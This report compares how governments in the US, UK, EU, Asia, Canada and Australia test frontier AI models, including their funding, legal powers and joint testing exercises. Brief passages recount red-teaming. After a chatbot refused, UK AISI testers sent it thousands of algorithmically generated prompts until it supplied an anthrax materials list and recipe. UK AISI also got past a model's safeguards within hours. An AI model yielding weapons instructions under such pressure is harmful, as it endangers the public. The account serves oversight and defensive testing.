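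In the House, Representative Jay Obernolte has called for making the centre a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June, would put the centre into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan drafted a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million and require every frontier developer to have an auditor licensed by the centre.

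Licensing would address a weakness of the September accord, because an auditor that let a client dictate its findings could lose its licence. But companies still wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. According to Transformer, by July the draft had little chance of passing in this Congress, mainly because most Democrats objected to how far it would override state laws.

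## How countries differ

Most of the testing described so far depends on agreements between governments and developers, and only a few governments can require testing. This table compares ten programmes as they stood in early December 2026.

| Programme | Legal basis | Who tests | What they test | Where findings go | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary agreements; Executive Order 14409 for cyber | CAISSI; the NSA for the cyber threshold | Frontier models, mainly for security risks | The developer and security agencies | Guidance and methods; reports on named models stopped in June 2026 |
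| United Kingdom | Voluntary agreements | UK AISI, with the National Cyber Security Centre | Frontier models: hacking, weapons, safeguards, loss of control | The developer, ministers and security agencies | Results for many named models; software |
| European Union | AI Act | The AI Office, contractors and appointed experts | General-purpose models, above all the most capable | The Commission, which can order changes | Rules and guidance; few test results |
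| Singapore | Voluntary | Its AI Safety Institute and private testing firms | Mainly applications built on models | The company that asked for the test | Software, methods and case studies |
| Japan | AI law without penalties | Its AI Safety Institute | Mostly test methods and behaviour in Japanese | Ministries and industry | Guides and software |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Developers, with a state institute | Safety of the largest models | The science ministry | Research and guidance |
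| India | Government programme | Universities | Bias, deepfakes, privacy | The programme's managers | Research and tools |
| China | Binding rules since 2023 | The provider, then the internet regulator | Public chatbots, mainly for banned content | The internet regulator | A list of approved services, without scores |
| Canada | Government programme | Its AI Safety Institute and funded researchers | Mostly research on the risks of advanced AI | Government | Research |
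| Australia | Government programme | Its AI Safety Institute, with national science agency staff | New models, and shared test methods | Ministries and regulators | Reports on joint tests |

Much of the difference comes from where the leading developers are and what each government wants from testing. American officials can get a lot done by asking, because the companies are in their jurisdiction. Britain has no major developer, so it needs to give foreign companies a reason to cooperate, and it offers them skilled testers. The EU can set conditions for selling in its large market. Chinese officials worried first about what chatbots would tell the public. Companies in Singapore mostly buy models instead of building them, so they have more use for tests of finished applications.

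### United Kingdom

UK AISI is a research organisation inside the government. According to AISI, in mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, and a budget of £66 million a year. It has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual accounts of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which ran the institute at the time (DSIT, 2026).

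UK AISI's budget is nearly nine times the US centre's regular funding. The British figure is £66 million, or about $88 million at the exchange rate in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The US centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press gives a similar ratio of about eight. Transformer also counts half of a two-year loan as US funding, which lowers the ratio to just under six.

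The Indian Express also mentions £360 million of government backing for UK AISI. That sum presumably covers several years, so comparing it with the centre's annual $10 million would exaggerate the gap about fivefold.

The gap is likely to widen. The 2025 Spending Review allotted UK AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and HM Treasury promised another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury didn't say what period the new money covers, but if it is three years, the institute's budget would rise to about £106 million a year.

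Part of this money pays for people who attack models full time. The Indian Express describes four of them asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and a recipe.

UK AISI publishes more about named models than the other programmes. It published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing.

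The institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC helped review the Zero Energy range and helped secure UK AISI's test environment after the July incident. UK AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was GCHQ's chief AI officer. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which announced the institute's new name in February 2025, also announced a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and a partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. It ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, so British tests may not detect that a model treats job applicants unfairly.

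UK AISI has also moved closer to the prime minister. When Andy Burnham's new government broke up DSIT in 2026, it moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. In September, Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and already the prime minister's AI adviser, became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to Burnham, and his office published the letter the next day.

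In the United States, critics worry that a similar closeness to the White House could lead officials to suppress findings. Officials in Britain could do the same, but UK AISI still publishes results, so readers can check more there. If it stopped publishing, the two countries' arrangements would look much more alike.

Two other items in the 2026 Budget could affect the institute's independence. The government will spend £40 million on a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). If the unit is separate from UK AISI, it could also investigate incidents in the institute's own tests. A new AI Biosecurity Lab will get up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, about three times UK AISI's annual budget. The credits give the government a reason to stay on good terms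 with two companies whose models it tests, even though UK AISI doesn't receive them.

UK AISI has no regulatory powers. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether it would get binding powers, the minister replied that it was committed to rigorous scientific research (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). Britain still had no comprehensive AI law in autumn 2026 (Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*). AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised that October to legislate "wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that his plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers (IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

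### What happened when Washington objected

In June 2026 a British minister told the Lords that UK AISI was among the very few bodies to get Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That position looked much weaker three months later, after Anthropic did not share Mythos 5.1 and the Trump administration then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

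On 12 October, Narayan announced that UK AISI was testing the latest models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

It is unclear how much access Britain lost. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that Washington had blocked all testing bodies outside the United States, but Business Standard reported only a request, and ministers never confirmed a wider loss. UK AISI had also suspended its own riskiest cyber tests after the July incident and was ready to resume most testing only by 1 October, so some of the gap in testing that autumn may have resulted from its own decision. By November it was running GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, so any general block had ended.

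### European Union

The EU has three kinds of testing programme, and only the AI Office's work is mainly about frontier models.

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on law, standards or research funding, so the number isn't directly comparable with UK AISI's technical staff. The Commission buys some of the skills it lacks. In 2025 it invited bids for technical help with evaluating risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, with a budget of about €9 million, which is about what UK AISI spends in six weeks.

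The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. The panel advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. An alert can lead the Commission to evaluate the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from the developer. Neither Britain nor the United States gives outside experts such a formal way to start an official inquiry. The alert system is likely to work best for models already on sale, since the experts have little chance to suspect a risk in a model they have never seen.

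The Testing and Experimentation Facilities are a separate programme, which the EU and its member states have funded with more than €220 million since 2023. Companies can use them to try nearly finished products, such as a weeding robot, under realistic conditions in agriculture, health care, manufacturing and cities. They are sector testbeds like those of the US Energy Department, but for different industries. They might test a product that contains a frontier model, but they were not set up to measure what an attacker could do with the model.

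National regulatory sandboxes are for companies that want help meeting the AI Act's rules. Spain started early, choosing 12 high-risk systems for its sandbox in April 2025. Every member state originally had to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026, but the Council and the European Parliament agreed in May 2026 on amendments to the Act that moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. Most participants will probably be companies with a specific product, such as software for screening job applicants. The Commission's proposal for the same amendments included an EU-level sandbox for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. That sandbox would come closer to frontier models, but it would still be meant to help companies comply.

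### Singapore, Japan, South Korea and India

Singapore has concentrated on tools that companies can use themselves. The government launched AI Verify in 2022 and released the software for free a year later. Companies use it to answer questions about how they manage an AI system and to run technical tests for fairness, robustness and explainability. A newer tool, Project Moonshot, runs benchmarks and red-teaming on applications that use language models.

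Free software doesn't help a company that doesn't know what to test, so Singapore also ran a pilot in 2025 that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing firms. It then opened an ongoing version, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Despite its name, this is more like a service for matching companies with testers than like the EU's sandboxes. For example, a testing firm can check whether a bank's mortgage assistant invents interest rates or reveals another customer's details. UK AISI's tests would not check for either problem, even if they were run on the same underlying model.

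A bank can fix its own instructions and filters after such a test, but only the developer can retrain the model, so Singapore needs a way to report flaws in the model itself to the developer. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, works on the models more directly, and much of its influence abroad comes from leading joint tests.

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, inside a public agency for information technology, with several ministries taking part. Its early publications were guides to evaluation and red-teaming. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate harmful cases and give advice but contains no penalties, so developers can ignore the institute's guidance.

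South Korea has gone further by giving its institute a basis in law. The institute opened in November 2024 within a state electronics laboratory. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires developers of the largest models to identify and reduce risks and report the results to the science ministry. The threshold is 10^26 computing operations in training, the same as California's. The law makes the developer responsible for testing and leaves the institute to supply expertise. Fines are capped at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least a year. The ministry's disapproval probably matters more than the fines to a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model.

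India announced its AI safety institute in January 2025 as a central hub working with universities and other research bodies. Its projects include detecting deepfakes, reducing bias and protecting privacy. These are sensible priorities for a country with many languages and hundreds of millions of new users, but they don't involve testing unreleased frontier models.

### China

China requires tests before a company can offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most chatbots. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, the provider carries out a security assessment and files it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials can then test the service with their own questions.

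A technical document of February 2024, which later became the basis for a national standard, set out the assessment in detail. The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination and violations of privacy. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a second set of questions, which it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a third set, which it should. Few Western safety tests set a formal limit on excessive refusals.

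The sample is large enough to apply the 90% rule fairly precisely, so a service with a true pass rate of 88% would have only about a 3% chance of passing. But a provider can tune its model on its own question bank until it passes, and the result is then poor evidence of how the model handles anyone else's questions. The regulator partly corrects for this by asking its own questions, but it doesn't publish them or the scores.

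By the end of March 2025 the regulator had listed 346 registered services. The rules don't apply to a model a company uses only internally or offers only abroad, and they weren't designed for the risks that UK AISI studies. A government-backed framework from September 2025 discusses weapons knowledge and loss of control, but a chatbot can pass the 2024 assessment without anyone measuring how well it can attack a network.

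The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, is a coalition of universities and research institutes that represents China in international discussions. It cannot require developers to hand over models. Its members do some frontier testing. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, produced the evaluations that used Inspect and the Pass@5 metric.

### Canada and Australia

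Canada set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute divides its work between government scientists and a research programme run by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. With that budget, it makes sense for the institute to fund research and take part in shared tests before trying to copy UK AISI.

Before Australia had its own institute, researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, supplied expertise for joint tests. Australia announced the institute in November 2025, with just under A$30 million in funding, and opened it in 2026. The Medicare breach came within months of the opening, and OpenAI emailed another agency about it, so a testing institute does little for incident response unless developers know where to report.

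### The joint tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten member governments, according to AISI: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India aren't members. The Network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the United Kingdom now coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. It published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025.

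| Exercise | Models | Subject | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented answers, performance in several languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models | Harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom |
| July 2025 | Open and closed models | Agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud, cybersecurity | United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan |

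*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the purpose of the February exercise as building a better shared way to test across languages. Members used Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both a language model and people who spoke the languages graded the answers.

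The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The differences between languages are harder to interpret because the grading model agreed with human graders more often in some languages than in others. In a hypothetical example, a model gives harmful answers to 20% of requests in both English and Kiswahili. The grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers in both languages, but it catches 95% of harmful answers in English and only 70% in Kiswahili. The reported rates of harmful answers would be about 21% in English and 16% in Kiswahili, so the model would look safer in Kiswahili only because the grader missed more harmful answers in that language.

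The sample sizes add to the uncertainty. With roughly 600 prompts per language, a rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 3 points. If those prompts are split evenly among five types of harm, each type has about 120, and the margin grows to about 7 points. The exercise was therefore more useful for learning how to run multilingual tests than for ranking languages by safety. Testers learned, among other things, that translators need to adapt prompts to the local culture and that human graders need clearer instructions.

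The third exercise moved on to agents. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists its three subjects as leaks, fraud and cybersecurity. Singapore's institute led the work on the first two, and UK AISI led the third. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), which is some evidence that it has technical skills of its own. AISI described the aim as building common practices for testing agents. The participants paid more attention to methods than to scores, which was sensible because the tasks came from public benchmarks and the models might have been trained on the answers.

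American participation in the joint testing exercises seems to have declined. The United States helped lead the first exercise but not the later ones, and the British and Australian lists of participants in the later ones omit it. It may still have taken part, because Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* counts ten countries, which would have to include the United States if only members took part.

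These exercises reveal more about disagreements between graders than between laboratories. Fable 5 is a better example of disagreement between laboratories. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers praised its safeguards but that UK AISI got past them within hours. Both could be right, because safeguards can be stronger than any competitor's and still fail against a skilled team. The two institutes may also have tested different versions or different requests. To find out, they would need to attack the same version with the same time limit and the same rule for what counts as a success. Such a joint exercise would be more useful than another round of public benchmarks, but the developer would have to agree to it.

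### Do compulsory powers lead to more testing?

The evidence so far suggests that stronger legal powers do not lead to more government testing of frontier models. UK AISI has tested more than 30 models with no legal powers, and the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations under voluntary agreements by May 2026. These counts are not directly comparable, because one model can have several evaluations. The EU has the strongest powers over these models but has done little public testing, though its powers are still too new to judge.

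China is the best evidence that a law can increase testing. Its rules led to assessments of hundreds of services, many of which would probably never have gone through a voluntary programme. A Chinese company must file its assessment before launch, whereas the European Commission needs a reason to open an evaluation. A law therefore increases testing most reliably when it makes the test a condition of release. But such a law doesn't ensure that the test measures the right thing. Testing a model with questions about banned content, for example, doesn't show whether it could take over a company network.

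Counts of government tests also leave out the testing that laws require developers to do. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including with adversarial testing, and South Korea's law has a similar aim. Such rules may have led companies to test a good deal more, but outsiders can't easily measure the extra testing or separate it from tests the companies would have run anyway.

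### Do technical staff matter more than legal authority?

UK AISI has far more staff than its American counterpart, and developers' 2026 system cards credit it with more of the published jailbreaks. This is weak evidence that staff matter. It can't show that staff matter more than authority, because neither institute can compel a developer to act.

The EU has more authority but seems to have fewer specialists. It decided to pay outside evaluators, which suggests that its legal powers were of limited use without people who could exercise them. Specialists are hard to hire everywhere. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector.

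The events of September count against the claim. UK AISI's testers were presumably as skilled then as in June, but a request from the US government put their access in doubt. Similarly, in June, officials largely left CAISI out of the decision on Mythos and Fable, even though Transformer describes its technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington.

A British law might not have protected UK AISI's access to American models. Parliament could forbid companies to sell a new model in Britain until the institute had tested it. An American developer would then have a commercial reason, which it now lacks, to ask the US government for permission to share the model. But the developer could instead release the model in Britain months late, and the US government could use export controls to prevent sharing. For a country without its own frontier developers, relations with the US government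 may matter more than staff or domestic law.

A government starting from nothing should hire testers before it seeks broad legal powers. UK AISI's staff had no statutory powers, but they found flaws that developers then tried to fix. A regulator with strong statutory powers but no testers would have to rely on developers to tell it what their models can do.
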